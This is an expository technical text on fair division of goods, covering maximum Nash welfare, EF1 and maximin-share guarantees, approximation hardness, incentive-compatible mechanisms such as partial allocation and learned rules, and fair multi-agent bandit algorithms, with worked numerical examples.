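In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, rescaled here to whole numbers, agent 1 values three goods at 5, 5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 4, 4 and 2. Good 3 should go to agent 2, since agent 1 doesn't value it. Goods 1 and 2 are interchangeable, which leaves three allocations to compare, in which agent 1 gets both, one or neither of them.

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Utilities | Sum | Product | EF1 |
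|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods 1 and 2 | Good 3 | 10 and 2 | 12 | 20 | No |
| Good 1 | Goods 2 and 3 | 5 and 6 | 11 | 30 | Yes |
| Nothing | All three | 0 and 10 | 10 | 0 | No |

The utilitarian rule gives the first row. Agent 2 then values its own bundle at 2 and would value agent 1's bundle at 4 even with one good removed from it. Maximising the product of the agents' values gives the second row, where neither agent envies the other. This allocation is still not proportionally fair, because switching to the first row would raise agent 1's value by 100% and lower agent 2's by only 67%.

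The max-min rule can violate EF1 too. Suppose three agents each spread 30 points over four goods. The first puts all 30 on good 1. The second puts 20 on good 1 and 5 each on goods 3 and 4. The third puts 6 on good 2 and 12 each on goods 3 and 4. The first agent must get good 1, since it values nothing else. The max-min rule then gives goods 3 and 4 to the second agent and good 2 to the third, for utilities of 10 and 6. This violates EF1 because, even after removing one of the second agent's goods, the third agent values the other at 12, twice the value of its own bundle. Maximizing the product of utilities instead gives the third agent one of those two goods, which changes the utilities to 5 and 18.

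### How much each agent is sure to get

EF1 and Pareto efficiency together permit some poor outcomes. If one agent values two goods equally and another wants only the second good, giving both to the first agent satisfies both conditions. Maximising the product of the agents' utilities gives each agent one good.

A second benchmark shows the difference more generally. An agent's *maximin share* is the most it could guarantee itself if it divided the goods into n bundles and then received the worst one. Any allocation that is EF1 and Pareto efficient gives each agent at least 1/n of this share. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising Nash welfare gives each agent at least a fraction

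2 / (1 + √(4n − 3))

of it, which is about 0.62 for two agents, 0.5 for three and 0.28 for ten. Their proof considers two transfers from j to i, one of j's good that i values most and one of everything else in j's bundle. Neither can raise the product, and together these facts imply that the more i values j's best good, the less it can value the rest.

The bound is exact. For example, suppose the first of three agents values one ordinary good at 1, two heavy goods at just under 2 each and two light goods at just under 1/2 each. The other two agents each value only one heavy good, at 2/3, and one light good, at 1/3, and they want different goods. Maximizing the product of utilities leaves the first agent with only the ordinary good, because giving it a heavy good as well would slightly less than triple its utility but cut the previous owner's to a third. The first agent could have divided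 the goods into three bundles worth almost 2 each, so it gets about half its maximin share.

Such cases are rare in practice. Caragiannis and colleagues tested the rule on 1,281 problems that people had entered on Spliddit, a free website for fair division. Every agent received its full maximin share in more than 95% of the problems, and at least three quarters of it in all of them.

These guarantees need an extra rule for when no allocation gives every agent positive utility. *Maximum Nash Welfare and Other Stories About EFX* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which two agents want only good 1 and a third wants goods 2 and 3. The product of utilities is zero for every allocation, so giving all three goods to the third agent ties for the maximum. Removing agents who can never get anything, as Yaïche and colleagues do for data networks, doesn't help, because either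 of the first two could have good 1. The standard rule is to find a largest set of agents who can all have positive utility at once, and then maximise the product within that set. The others get nothing. In the example, the third agent gets goods 2 and 3 and one of the first two gets good 1. The rule doesn't determine which one, so a coin toss may be the fairest way to decide.

### Why only the product works

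A *welfarist* rule chooses the allocation that maximises some function f of the agents' utilities. *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) considers functions that add up one term per agent, such as the alpha-fair objectives, and shows that only maximum Nash welfare guarantees EF1. *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) proves the same for every f that is continuous and strictly increasing when utilities are positive.

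The argument is easiest to follow with two agents. Take 2k ordinary goods, each worth a to the first agent and b to the second, and one extra good worth slightly less than a to the first agent and nothing to the second. Under EF1, each agent must get exactly k ordinary goods, and the extra good goes to the first agent. The rule must therefore rank utilities of about (k + 1)a and kb at least as high as about ka and (k + 1)b, the utilities if one ordinary good moved to the second agent. Reversing the agents' roles gives the opposite ranking, so the two outcomes tie. Multiplying one agent's utility by (k + 1)/k and dividing the other's by the same factor thus leaves f unchanged. Combining such factors gives every positive fraction, and continuity extends the result to all positive numbers, so f can depend only on the product of the utilities.

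*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) showed that the product remains the only choice even if fairness is weakened to require only that envy disappears after removing k goods, for some fixed k. The same holds if each agent need only be within k goods of 1/n of the total value. The proof uses many small identical goods, so k of them hardly matter and the rule has to divide them almost equally. If this division gives utilities xᵢ, then f must rank it at least as high as any alternative yᵢ for which Σᵢ yᵢ/xᵢ = n. This is the borderline case of Kelly's condition, so proportional fairness reappears as the goods become finely divisible.

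These theorems cover only welfarist rules and allow any non-negative values. The draft also guarantees EF1, but it is not welfarist. Celine and colleagues also mention a rule based on harmonic numbers that satisfies EF1 whenever all values are whole numbers, and that can produce a larger total utility. Values are whole numbers on websites that ask users to distribute points, so the case for the product there also depends on its other properties, such as being unaffected by the scale of each agent's values.

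*EFX* is a stricter standard than EF1 because removing any good from the envied bundle, even the least valuable, must end the envy. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that maximizing Nash welfare always satisfies EFX if the goods take at most two different values, but not always if they take three. In *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*, Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025) let each agent have its own pair of positive values. Maximizing Nash welfare then still guarantees each agent two thirds of what EFX requires and two thirds of its maximin share, for any number of agents. With three values, the EFX guarantee disappears and the maximin share guarantee shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows.

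### How hard the largest product is to find

Maximising the product of utilities is NP-hard when goods are indivisible, even for two agents who agree on the value of every good, whereas a convex programme does it efficiently when goods are divisible. The two agents' utilities have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when the bundles are as equal in value as possible. Finding such bundles would settle whether a list of numbers can be split into two sets with equal sums, which is an NP-hard problem.

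An algorithm has an approximation factor of α if it always reaches at least 1/α of the maximum Nash welfare, measured as a geometric mean. For additive valuations, Garg, Hoefer and Mehlhorn proved that no efficient algorithm can achieve a factor below √(8/7), about 1.069, unless P = NP. *Improved Hardness Results for Nash Social Welfare, Budgeted Allocation and GAP* (Viswanathan, May 2026) raised this lower bound to the cube root of 81/65, about 1.076, assuming the unique games conjecture. This unproved conjecture states that, for a certain type of constraint problem, it is NP-hard to tell whether nearly all the constraints can be satisfied at once or almost none can.

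The number comes from a construction in which two thirds of the agents can each get a large good. The remaining third should get all the small goods, each of which has value to only four agents. In the favourable case, some choice of large-good owners leaves at least one of those four agents without a large good for every small good, so no small good is wasted. In the unfavourable case, every choice behaves as if it were random. All four agents who value a small good then own large goods with probability (2/3)⁴ = 16/81, so that share of the small goods' value is wasted. The average value received by the remaining third therefore falls by a factor of 81/65, which lowers the geometric mean across all agents by the cube root of that factor.

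### Prices for whole goods

Cole and Gkatzelis gave the first algorithm with a constant approximation factor, about 2.89. The market-based algorithm in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* lowered the factor to e^(1/e), about 1.445, plus an arbitrarily small error. As in the Fisher market, it assigns a price to every good and keeps each good with an agent for whom no other good offers more value per unit of money. It then moves whole goods and adjusts prices until each agent's bundle costs at least as much as any other agent's bundle without its most expensive good.

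The balance in spending makes the allocation EF1. Let rᵢ be the most value agent i can get per unit of money. Agent i values its own bundle at exactly rᵢ times the bundle's price, and any other bundle at most at rᵢ times that bundle's price. So if agent i's bundle costs at least as much as another agent's bundle with one good removed, agent i doesn't envy that reduced bundle.

Prices also give an upper bound on the unknown optimum. Dividing each agent's utility by rᵢ doesn't change which allocation has the largest product. After this rescaling, each agent values its own bundle at the bundle's price and every other bundle at no more than its price. So the optimum is no larger than it would be if all agents valued every good at its price. In that simpler problem, with identical valuations, any EF1 allocation is within a factor of e^(1/e) of the optimum.

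An example with three agents almost reaches this factor. There are two houses, each worth far more than everything else, and small goods worth 3 in total. Giving two agents a house each and dividing the small goods equally is EF1, because removing a house leaves only small goods worth 1. Giving all the small goods to the third agent instead triples its utility and barely lowers the others', so the geometric mean grows by a factor of almost the cube root of 3, about 1.442. If one in every x agents has no house, the factor is x^(1/x), which is largest at x = e.

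*A Better-than-e^{1/e} Approximation Algorithm* (Viswanathan, July 2026) lowered the factor by a small unspecified constant, the first improvement in eight years. The method first solves a linear programme that gives each agent a mixture of bundles, and then randomly rounds the mixtures to whole goods. The standard rounding loses the full factor of e^(1/e) only for agents like the one with the houses, whose mixtures contain a few very valuable goods and many minor ones. If most agents are like this, the new algorithm assigns the valuable goods first and shifts minor goods towards agents who missed out. A wide gap remains, since algorithms guarantee about 69% of the optimum and only guarantees above about 93% are provably impossible.

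### Substitutes and complements

Additive valuations cannot represent goods that affect each other's value. With *submodular* valuations, a good adds less to a larger bundle, as a second bicycle does, and maximum Nash welfare can then violate EF1. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, an agent's utility is the total value of its best two goods. Agent 1 values four goods at 1, 1, 0 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1. The largest product of utilities comes from giving the first two goods to agent 1 and the last two to agent 2, for utilities of 2 each. This violates EF1 because agent 2 values either of agent 1's goods alone at 2.5, more than its own bundle. Maximum Nash welfare still satisfies a weaker guarantee, that after one good is removed from another agent's bundle, the rest would add no more to an agent's utility than the agent already has. In the example, adding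 one of agent 1's goods would raise agent 2's utility by only 1.5, less than its current 2.

Approximation also becomes harder. Bebchuk (2025), in *NP-Hardness of Approximating Nash Social Welfare with Supermodular Valuations*, reports that the best factor for submodular valuations fell from 380 to just over 4, and that a factor below e/(e − 1), about 1.58, is NP-hard to achieve. (The paper prints "supermodular" for these results by mistake.)

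With *supermodular* valuations, goods are worth more together than separately, like a bat and a ball. Bebchuk proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can then guarantee a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP, even if only one agent has such a valuation and all the others are additive. The proof starts from a network in which every node has three links. Each node supplies three items, one for each of its links, and each link is an agent that needs an item from at least one of its two ends. Another agent's utility grows by an enormous factor for each node whose three items it holds. A good allocation must therefore serve all the links from as few nodes as possible, which is an NP-hard problem, and using even one node too many makes the allocation miss any fixed approximation factor. Caragiannis and colleagues also found supermodular cases in which no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto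 efficient.

### Choosing a method

Exact optimisation is practical for the problem sizes people usually face, despite the hardness results. Spliddit users divide 1,000 points among the goods, so every utility is a whole number up to 1,000. Caragiannis and colleagues use this in an integer programme that replaces the logarithm with straight segments matching it at every whole number, which makes the objective linear without changing the optimum. The programme solved random problems with 50 agents and 150 goods in under 30 seconds, and every real Spliddit problem in under three seconds. An instance the size of one user's inheritance, with about 1,400 goods for ten siblings, took about 15 seconds. The solver need not find the exact optimum, because any allocation whose sum of logarithms is within about one millionth of the maximum is still EF1 and Pareto efficient.

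Looser approximations lose that guarantee. If two agents value ten goods equally, a split of seven and three reaches 92% of the maximum Nash welfare, but the agent with three goods would still envy the other after one good was removed from the larger bundle. When exact optimisation is too slow, the market-based algorithm is a safer choice than one that only approximates the maximum Nash welfare, because its allocation is both EF1 and Pareto efficient. Its running time grows with the size of the values, so it suits problems where agents rate goods on a small point scale.

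Rounding the divisible solution can violate EF1. In an example by Caragiannis and colleagues with three agents and 31 goods, the divisible solution splits only one good, but giving that good whole to any of the agents violates EF1. The allocation with the largest product of utilities gives it to the second agent and compensates the first agent with nine goods of which that agent had no share in the divisible solution.

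If all agents agree on the value of every good, a greedy rule is usually enough. It hands out goods from most to least valuable, giving each one to the agent whose goods are worth the least so far, and always reaches at least 94% of the maximum Nash social welfare. *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a neural network trained on this problem matched the greedy rule's average result over 3,000 tests to four decimal places. The paper also proves that when every good is small compared with an average share, any EF1 allocation is close to the maximum, so optimising further gains little.

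Randomising restores proportional fairness. *Fair Division* (Walsh, 2020) describes random allocations as probability distributions over ordinary allocations, and notes that they can be fair and efficient before the draw. With additive valuations, one can solve the problem as if the goods were divisible, then use each agent's fraction of a good as the probability that the agent receives it. This also avoids the computational difficulty. In the three-good example, the proportionally fair lottery chooses the first row of the table with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. The expected utilities are 6.25 and 5, and their product is 31.25 instead of 30.

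In a quarter of cases, though, the draw gives agent 2 only good 3, and agent 2 then has more envy than EF1 allows. No other lottery with the same expected utilities avoids this, because agent 1 must receive 1.25 of the first two goods on average and so must sometimes receive both. Lotteries therefore suit decisions that recur often enough for the results to average out. Caragiannis and colleagues consider them hardly appropriate for the one-off divisions typical of Spliddit, where maximising the product over whole goods gives a guarantee that holds for the actual result.

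## Allocating when agents can misreport their utilities

The methods so far assume that the planner knows the agents' utilities or that agents reveal them by reacting to prices. If the planner has to ask agents for their utilities, an agent can sometimes get more by giving a false answer. An allocation rule is *incentive compatible* if no agent gains by misreporting its utility. The proportionally fair rule is not incentive compatible.

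### How a false report pays

Take the two agents from the section on prices, who value two resources at (1, 1/2) and (1, 1/4) and each get 0.75 when both report truthfully. Suppose the first agent reports r instead of 1/2 for resource 2. As long as r is above 1/4, the rule still gives it all of resource 2, plus the fraction a of resource 1 that maximises (a + r)(1 − a). That fraction is (1 − r)/2, so the agent's true utility is

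(1 − r)/2 + 1/2 = 1 − r/2.

As r falls from 1/2 towards 1/4, this utility rises from 0.75 towards 0.875, a gain of about 17%. The second agent's utility falls from 0.75 towards 0.625.

The lie works by lowering the price of resource 2 from 2/3 to 0.4, which leaves the first agent 0.6 of its budget for resource 1 instead of 1/3. But if r drops below 1/4, the rule gives resource 2 to the second agent, and the first agent's utility falls to 0.625. To lie profitably, the first agent therefore needs a good idea of what the second will report.

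An agent's *exploitability* is the most it can gain by misreporting while the others report truthfully. Here it is 0.125 for the first agent and zero for the second.

A planner could charge agents for the harm their claims do to others, but teams sharing a company's computers, or hospitals asking for donated supplies, usually don't pay. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, note that without payments, no incentive-compatible rule can always produce the proportionally fair allocation, even with two agents and two goods. *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) proves a similar limit for divisible goods under assignment constraints, where incentive compatibility, fairness and efficiency are incompatible, although any two can be combined in some form.

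### Keeping a fraction of the fair bundle

Cole and colleagues replace payments with waste. Their *partial allocation mechanism* has three steps:

1. Compute the proportionally fair allocation x from all the reports.
2. For each agent i, compute the allocation x₋ᵢ that would be proportionally fair if i were absent.
3. Give agent i a fraction fᵢ of its bundle in x and discard the rest, where

fᵢ = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x) / ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ uⱼ(x₋ᵢ).

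The fraction measures how much agent i's presence harms the others. If they would do just as well without it, agent i keeps everything.

In the example, the second agent would get 1.25 alone and gets 0.75 in the fair allocation, so the first agent keeps 0.75/1.25 = 0.6 of its bundle. The first agent would get 1.5 alone, so the second keeps 0.75/1.5 = 0.5. The final utilities are 0.45 and 0.375.

Truth is now the first agent's best report. If it reports r, its fair bundle is worth 1 − r/2 to it, and the second agent's utility is (1 + r)/2. The first agent ends up with

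(1 − r/2) × (1 + r)/2 ÷ 1.25 = (2 − r)(1 + r)/5,

which is largest at r = 1/2. Reporting just above 1/4 would still get it a better bundle, but it would keep only half of that bundle and end up with about 0.4375.

In general, agent i's final utility is its true utility from x multiplied by fᵢ. The denominator of fᵢ doesn't depend on i's report, and the rest of the expression is the product of i's true utility and the others' reported utilities. The fair rule maximises this product when i reports truthfully, so i can't gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The proof requires that a fraction f of a bundle be worth f times the whole, as with linear utilities or with goods used in fixed proportions.

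Kelly's condition limits the waste. If agent i leaves, it loses 100%, so the other agents' relative gains can sum to at most 1. The product of their utilities grows most when they share this gain equally, which gives

fᵢ ≥ (1 + 1/(n − 1))^−(n−1).

The right side is 1/2 for two agents, about 0.44 for three and 0.39 for ten, and it never falls below 1/e, so every agent gets at least 1/e, or about 36.8%, of its proportionally fair utility. With linear utilities, the allocation is also envy-free.

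No incentive-compatible rule can guarantee more than a fraction (n + 1)/(2n) of the fair utility, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Cole and colleagues prove this with an example in which each of n agents has a different favourite good, which it values at kn, and everyone values the ordinary goods at 1 each. The fair allocation gives each agent its favourite and k ordinary goods, for a utility of about kn + k. If one agent claims to value all goods equally, the fair allocation for these reports gives the other agents their favourites and the liar everything else. A rule that guarantees a fraction ρ of the fair utility must then give the liar about ρ of those goods, including ρ of its favourite. Its true utility for this share is about 2ρkn, so an incentive-compatible rule must give every agent at least that much when all report truthfully. The agents can't all get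 more than kn + k, because the fair allocation is Pareto efficient, so ρ is at most about (n + 1)/(2n).

The mechanism wastes most when the agents want the same things. If ten agents share a single good, it discards 61% of it. An equal split of that good would waste nothing, and it would also be incentive compatible because it ignores the reports. The equal split is also better for both agents in the two-agent example, giving them 0.75 and 0.625 instead of 0.45 and 0.375. Partial allocation does better when tastes differ widely. If every agent wants a different good, nobody's presence harms anyone else, so each agent gets all of its good instead of the 1/n it would get from an equal split.

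### Settings where honesty is cheaper

Cole and colleagues offer a second incentive-compatible rule, Strong Demand Matching, for settings where many agents compete for few goods. Their motivating case is the Czechoslovak privatisation of the early 1990s, in which citizens used vouchers bought at a low fixed price to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. Suppose each agent has a budget of 1 and good j has an equilibrium price of pⱼ. The rule guarantees every agent a fraction minⱼ(pⱼ/⌈pⱼ⌉) of its fair utility, where ⌈pⱼ⌉ is pⱼ rounded up to a whole number. If every good has a price of at least 100, equal to the combined budgets of a hundred agents, this fraction is at least 99%.

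Cloud computing jobs need resources such as processors and memory in fixed ratios, so agents have fewer ways to misreport their utilities. *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2026) gives an incentive-compatible rule for two types of resource that is also envy-free and Pareto efficient, and loses at most 1/n of the welfare of the best fair allocation. With three or more types, any incentive-compatible rule that gives agents at least what they would get from an equal split can fall short of the best fair allocation by a factor of up to m, the number of resource types. Randomising doesn't improve this worst case.

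Honest reporting is also easier to obtain when receiving too much makes agents worse off. Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands*, study a planner who visits agents one after another, knows the distribution of each agent's demand but not the demand itself, and can't charge for supplies. An agent's utility rises until its demand is met and falls if it receives more. They show that every deterministic incentive-compatible rule is equivalent to the planner fixing a menu of possible amounts and giving each agent the one it likes best. The simplest menu is a cap, which gives agents whatever they request up to a limit. An agent then gains nothing by exaggerating its demand, because it would receive either a surplus it doesn't want or the same capped amount.

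In a problem with two agents, some cap is optimal if surplus supplies reduce the first agent's utility by little enough. If the reduction is large, a menu with gaps can do better. Salamat and colleagues found in simulations that ignoring strategic reports can lower the planner's objective much more than enforcing honesty does, especially when supplies are neither very scarce nor plentiful. Their objective is a version of max-min fairness, based on the fraction of each agent's demand that the planner meets, so the size of the loss may differ under proportional fairness.

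Misreporting is hardest to handle when goods are indivisible. *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) recounts that, even for two agents, no deterministic incentive-compatible rule that allocates every good can give a reasonable fairness guarantee. Such rules can do little better than letting one agent pick a single good and giving the other the rest. Recent work therefore uses randomised rules under which truthful reporting maximises an agent's expected utility, while still requiring every allocation the rule might produce to be fair.

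### What lying costs if nothing prevents it

The planner could also keep the proportionally fair rule and accept that some agents will lie. The *incentive ratio* of a rule is the largest factor by which misreporting can multiply an agent's utility. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) proved that the rule that maximises Nash welfare has an incentive ratio of 2 for any concave utilities over ways of dividing a budget.

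Their proof reuses the 1/e bound. Let x be the allocation when agent i is truthful and y the allocation after it lies. The others' product of utilities under y is at least 1/e of what it would be without agent i, and under x it is no more than it would be without agent i. The ratios uⱼ(y)/uⱼ(x) for the other n − 1 agents therefore have a product of at least 1/e. An arithmetic mean is at least as large as a geometric mean, so these ratios sum to at least

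(n − 1)e^(−1/(n−1)) > n − 2.

By Kelly's condition, all n ratios sum to at most n. That leaves less than 2 for the liar.

When a rule divides a public budget among projects, a voter can nearly double her utility by misreporting which projects she likes. Suppose about half the voters want a popular project, and most of the rest would accept any of several similar niche projects. One voter likes the popular project and one of the niche projects. If she reports this truthfully, the rule may spend half the budget on the popular project and the other half on niche projects she doesn't like. If she claims to like only her niche project, the rule can satisfy both her and the flexible voters by moving the second half to that project. She then likes everything the budget funds, so her utility rises from about 1/2 to 1.

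Aziz and colleagues also proved that 2 is the lowest ratio achievable by any rule with the same group fairness guarantee, average fair share. They then simulated votes with 100 voters and ten projects and looked for the lie that would gain a voter the most. Some voter could gain by lying in essentially every vote, but the largest gain averaged only 11% to 18%, depending on how they generated the votes. Under a max-min rule, the largest gain averaged 73% to 74%, and in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of projects. The max-min rule is easy to manipulate because it favors the worst-off voters, and a voter can look badly off by hiding her support for projects that others will fund anyway.

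Agents can gain more by lying as a group than alone. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that when c agents coordinate their lies about divisible goods, one of them can multiply its utility by up to c + 1 while the other members lose nothing. But they can't all more than double their utilities at once, which matters if members can't compensate each other afterwards. Taking turns to pick indivisible goods also has an incentive ratio of 2 for a single liar, but a coalition of two or more can increase one member's utility by an unlimited factor.

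Whatever the others report, the fair rule still gives an honest agent at least 1/n of the most it could get, because the proof of that guarantee uses only the agent's own true utility. With linear utilities, an honest agent also doesn't envy anyone, because budgets are still equal. In the example, after the first agent lies, the second agent values both bundles at 0.625.

When all agents can lie, the harm can be measured by the Nash welfare lost at equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own report. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016) proved in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* that with linear utilities, every equilibrium of the fair rule achieves at least half the maximum Nash welfare. When agents need goods in fixed proportions, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

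When agents can misreport their utilities, a recommended alternative to the proportionally fair rule is a procedure called Trading Post. Each agent divides a budget of tokens among the goods and receives a share of each good equal to its share of the tokens spent on it. An agent can affect only the prices of goods it spends on, whereas under the fair rule a false report can change how everyone else's budget is spent. At equilibrium, Trading Post achieves at least half the maximum Nash welfare for all concave utilities, and a variant gets arbitrarily close to the maximum when agents need goods in fixed proportions.

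In large populations, a single report has little influence. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) studies lotteries over bundles of goods among N agents. Changing one agent's report moves the overall distribution of reports by at most √2/N, and under the paper's conditions the possible gain from lying shrinks at the same rate. The result concerns a different allocation rule, but it supports the idea that misreporting is the greatest risk in small groups.

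### Learning a rule that is almost incentive compatible

Worst-case guarantees cover every possible set of utilities, including ones that never occur. A planner who knows which utilities are likely can aim for a rule that is nearly incentive compatible for those and wastes less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the general method, which is to represent the allocation rule by a neural network, train it on sampled utilities to raise welfare, and turn the incentive constraints into penalties that gradient methods can reduce.

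*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (2025) applies this method to proportional fairness. The agents' values, their demands and the available amounts follow a joint distribution F. Training looks for the network parameters ω that

maximise the expected logarithm of Nash welfare, subject to exploitability of at most ε over F.

When ε is large, the constraint has no effect and the best rule is the proportionally fair one. Lowering ε encourages more honest reporting but reduces welfare.

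An ordinary network that always allocates all of every resource cannot penalize an agent for exaggerating. An earlier design, ExS-Net, from *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023), solves this by adding an artificial agent whose share the planner withholds. For each resource, the network gives every agent a score, and an agent's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all agents' exponentials. If two real agents have scores of 0 and the artificial one has −ln 2, the shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so a fifth of the resource goes unused. The rule also caps each agent's allocation at its stated demand.

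An equal split ignores agents' reports, so it is incentive compatible without withholding anything. Both papers' claim that incentive compatibility is impossible without withholding is therefore too strong. But a rule that responds to reports can withhold resources to make lying less profitable.

ExS-Net has to learn fair division from examples, whereas the newer RPF-Net has it built in. A network computes a penalty from the agents' reports, and the mechanism chooses the allocation that maximises the proportional fairness objective plus this penalty. If the penalty is zero, the result is the proportionally fair allocation, so the network only has to learn where to depart from it. The penalty can also make the mechanism withhold some of a good. For example, with one agent, one unit of a good and a penalty term of −2x, the objective ln x − 2x is largest at x = 1/2, so half the good stays unallocated.

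Training requires knowing how the solution of the programme changes when the penalty does. The optimality conditions supply this, because they must continue to hold after a small change. Suppose a penalty λa discourages giving the first agent in the running example a fraction a of resource 1. The condition for the best a is

1/(a + 1/2) − 1/(1 − a) = λ.

Differentiating both sides gives

da/dλ = −1 / [1/(a + 1/2)² + 1/(1 − a)²],

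which is about −0.28 at λ = 0 and a = 1/4. Raising λ to 0.1 would therefore lower a by about 0.03. In a larger problem, the same calculation means solving a system of linear equations, and its result tells the training algorithm how to adjust every parameter of the network.

*Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* found that RPF-Net performed substantially better in simulations than both ExS-Net and a learned rule built on an ordinary neural network. The baselines differ from RPF-Net mainly in architecture, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from building on the fair programme.

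The paper also bounds the gap between the rule's performance on a finite training sample and its expected performance on F, and extends the analysis to cases where the rule is used on utilities from a different distribution. These bounds apply to averages, so an agent with unusual utilities may still have a large incentive to lie even if typical agents have almost none. The samples must also contain true utilities. If a planner trains the network on past reports to a manipulable rule, it will learn from misreported utilities as if they were true.

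Measured exploitability can also be too low, because finding an agent's best lie is an optimisation problem and the search may stop at a less profitable lie. Some learned rules avoid this problem by being incentive compatible whatever their parameters. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses a network that can never reject an agent for raising its bid, and charges each accepted agent the lowest bid that would have won. Truthful reporting is then optimal even if the network learned by imitating a manipulable rule. But this requires payments, which RPF-Net is meant to avoid.

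### Which loss to accept

For the two-agent example, the simpler options compare as follows.

| Rule and behaviour | First agent | Second agent | Nash welfare | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair rule, both truthful | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Nothing |
| Fair rule, first agent lies | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.74 | Nothing |
| Trading Post, at equilibrium | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.70 | Nothing |
| Equal split | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.68 | Nothing |
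| Partial allocation | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.41 | 47.5% of resource 1, 40% of resource 2 |

The lie lowers Nash welfare by about 1.4%, whereas using partial allocation to prevent the lie lowers Nash welfare by 45%. The lie harms the second agent, who would still prefer it to partial allocation. Handing out the discarded resources afterwards would not solve this, because agents would consider what they expect to get back when deciding what to report.

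When goods are divisible and can replace one another, accepting some lying is usually better than destroying resources to prevent it. An agent that lies alone can at most double its utility, typical gains in the budget simulations were far smaller, and a liar that misjudges the others can end up worse off. The case for accepting lies is weaker when agents need goods in fixed proportions, when a few large agents know each other's needs, or when groups can coordinate.

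Exact incentive compatibility matters more when the reports have a use beyond the allocation. The Czechoslovak government wanted its auction to reveal market prices for the firms as well as distribute shares fairly, and false reports would have distorted those prices. Exact incentive compatibility also means agents don't need to study one another, which would favour those with the time and information to do so. A learned rule is a reasonable compromise for a planner who allocates often to a stable population and can independently learn true utilities, such as by measuring how fast a computing job runs with different amounts of memory.

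## Learning agents' utilities by trial

A planner can also learn utilities by trying options and measuring what each agent gets. This doesn't rely on reports, and it works even when agents don't know what an option is worth to them until they experience it. But agents experience the results of whatever the planner tries, including bad options.

### Bandits with several agents

The standard model is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after a row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options and observes a random reward. Hossain, Micha and Shah (2021), in *Fair Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version with N agents, where every option gives each agent its own reward between 0 and 1. The options are shared decisions, such as how a conference organises its reviews, whereas the time slots and food donations discussed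 earlier go to one agent at a time and have values that are visible beforehand. An agent's utility is its expected reward, so an agent that never receives a reward has zero utility.

Suppose option A gives two agents utilities of (1, 0) and option B gives them (0, 0.5). The utilitarian choice is always A, which leaves the second agent with zero utility. If the learner instead picks A with probability a, the expected utilities are a and 0.5(1 − a), and their product is largest at a = 1/2. The fair choice is therefore a probability distribution over options, or *policy*. It passes Kelly's test because switching to A alone or B alone doubles one agent's utility and removes the other's, so the relative changes sum to zero. B's lower utility doesn't affect the probabilities, since rescaling an agent's utility doesn't change which policy is proportionally fair. In an example from Hossain and colleagues'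 paper, four agents want only the first option and six want only the second, and the fair probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

The learner doesn't know the mean rewards, so it will make mistakes. Let F(p) be the product of the agents' utilities under policy p, and p* the policy that maximises it. The *regret* is

Σₜ [F(p*) − F(pₜ)],

where pₜ is the policy in round t. In the example, F(p*) is 0.125, so a learner that always picks A loses 0.125 per round and its regret grows in proportion to T. A good algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The formula judges the policy and not the option drawn from it, so picking A in one round and B in the next costs nothing.

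### The upper-confidence-bound algorithm

The simplest method is to try every option a fixed number of times, then commit to the policy that looks best. Hossain and colleagues proved that its regret grows as T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm does better by mixing learning with use. The version in Jones, Nguyễn and Nguyen (2022), *An Efficient Algorithm for Fair Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandit with Low Regret*, works as follows:

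1. Try each option once.
2. For every agent and option, compute the average reward so far, m.
3. Add a margin for uncertainty to get an optimistic estimate, U = m + w, capped at 1.
4. Find the policy that would maximise the product of utilities if every U were the true mean.
5. Draw an option from that policy, record every agent's reward, and return to step 2.

If the learner has tried the option n times, the margin is

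w = √(12(1 − m)L/n) + 12L/n, with L = ln(4NKT/δ),

where δ is the probability of failure that the planner accepts.

In the example with A and B, suppose there are a million rounds, δ = 0.01, and rewards don't vary. After 10,000 trials of each option, the optimistic estimates are about (1, 0.19) for A and (0.19, 0.64) for B, and the algorithm picks A with probability 0.59. After 100,000 trials of each, the probability is 0.53. The margins are wide, but even a probability of 0.59 gives a product of utilities of 0.121, close to the maximum of 0.125.

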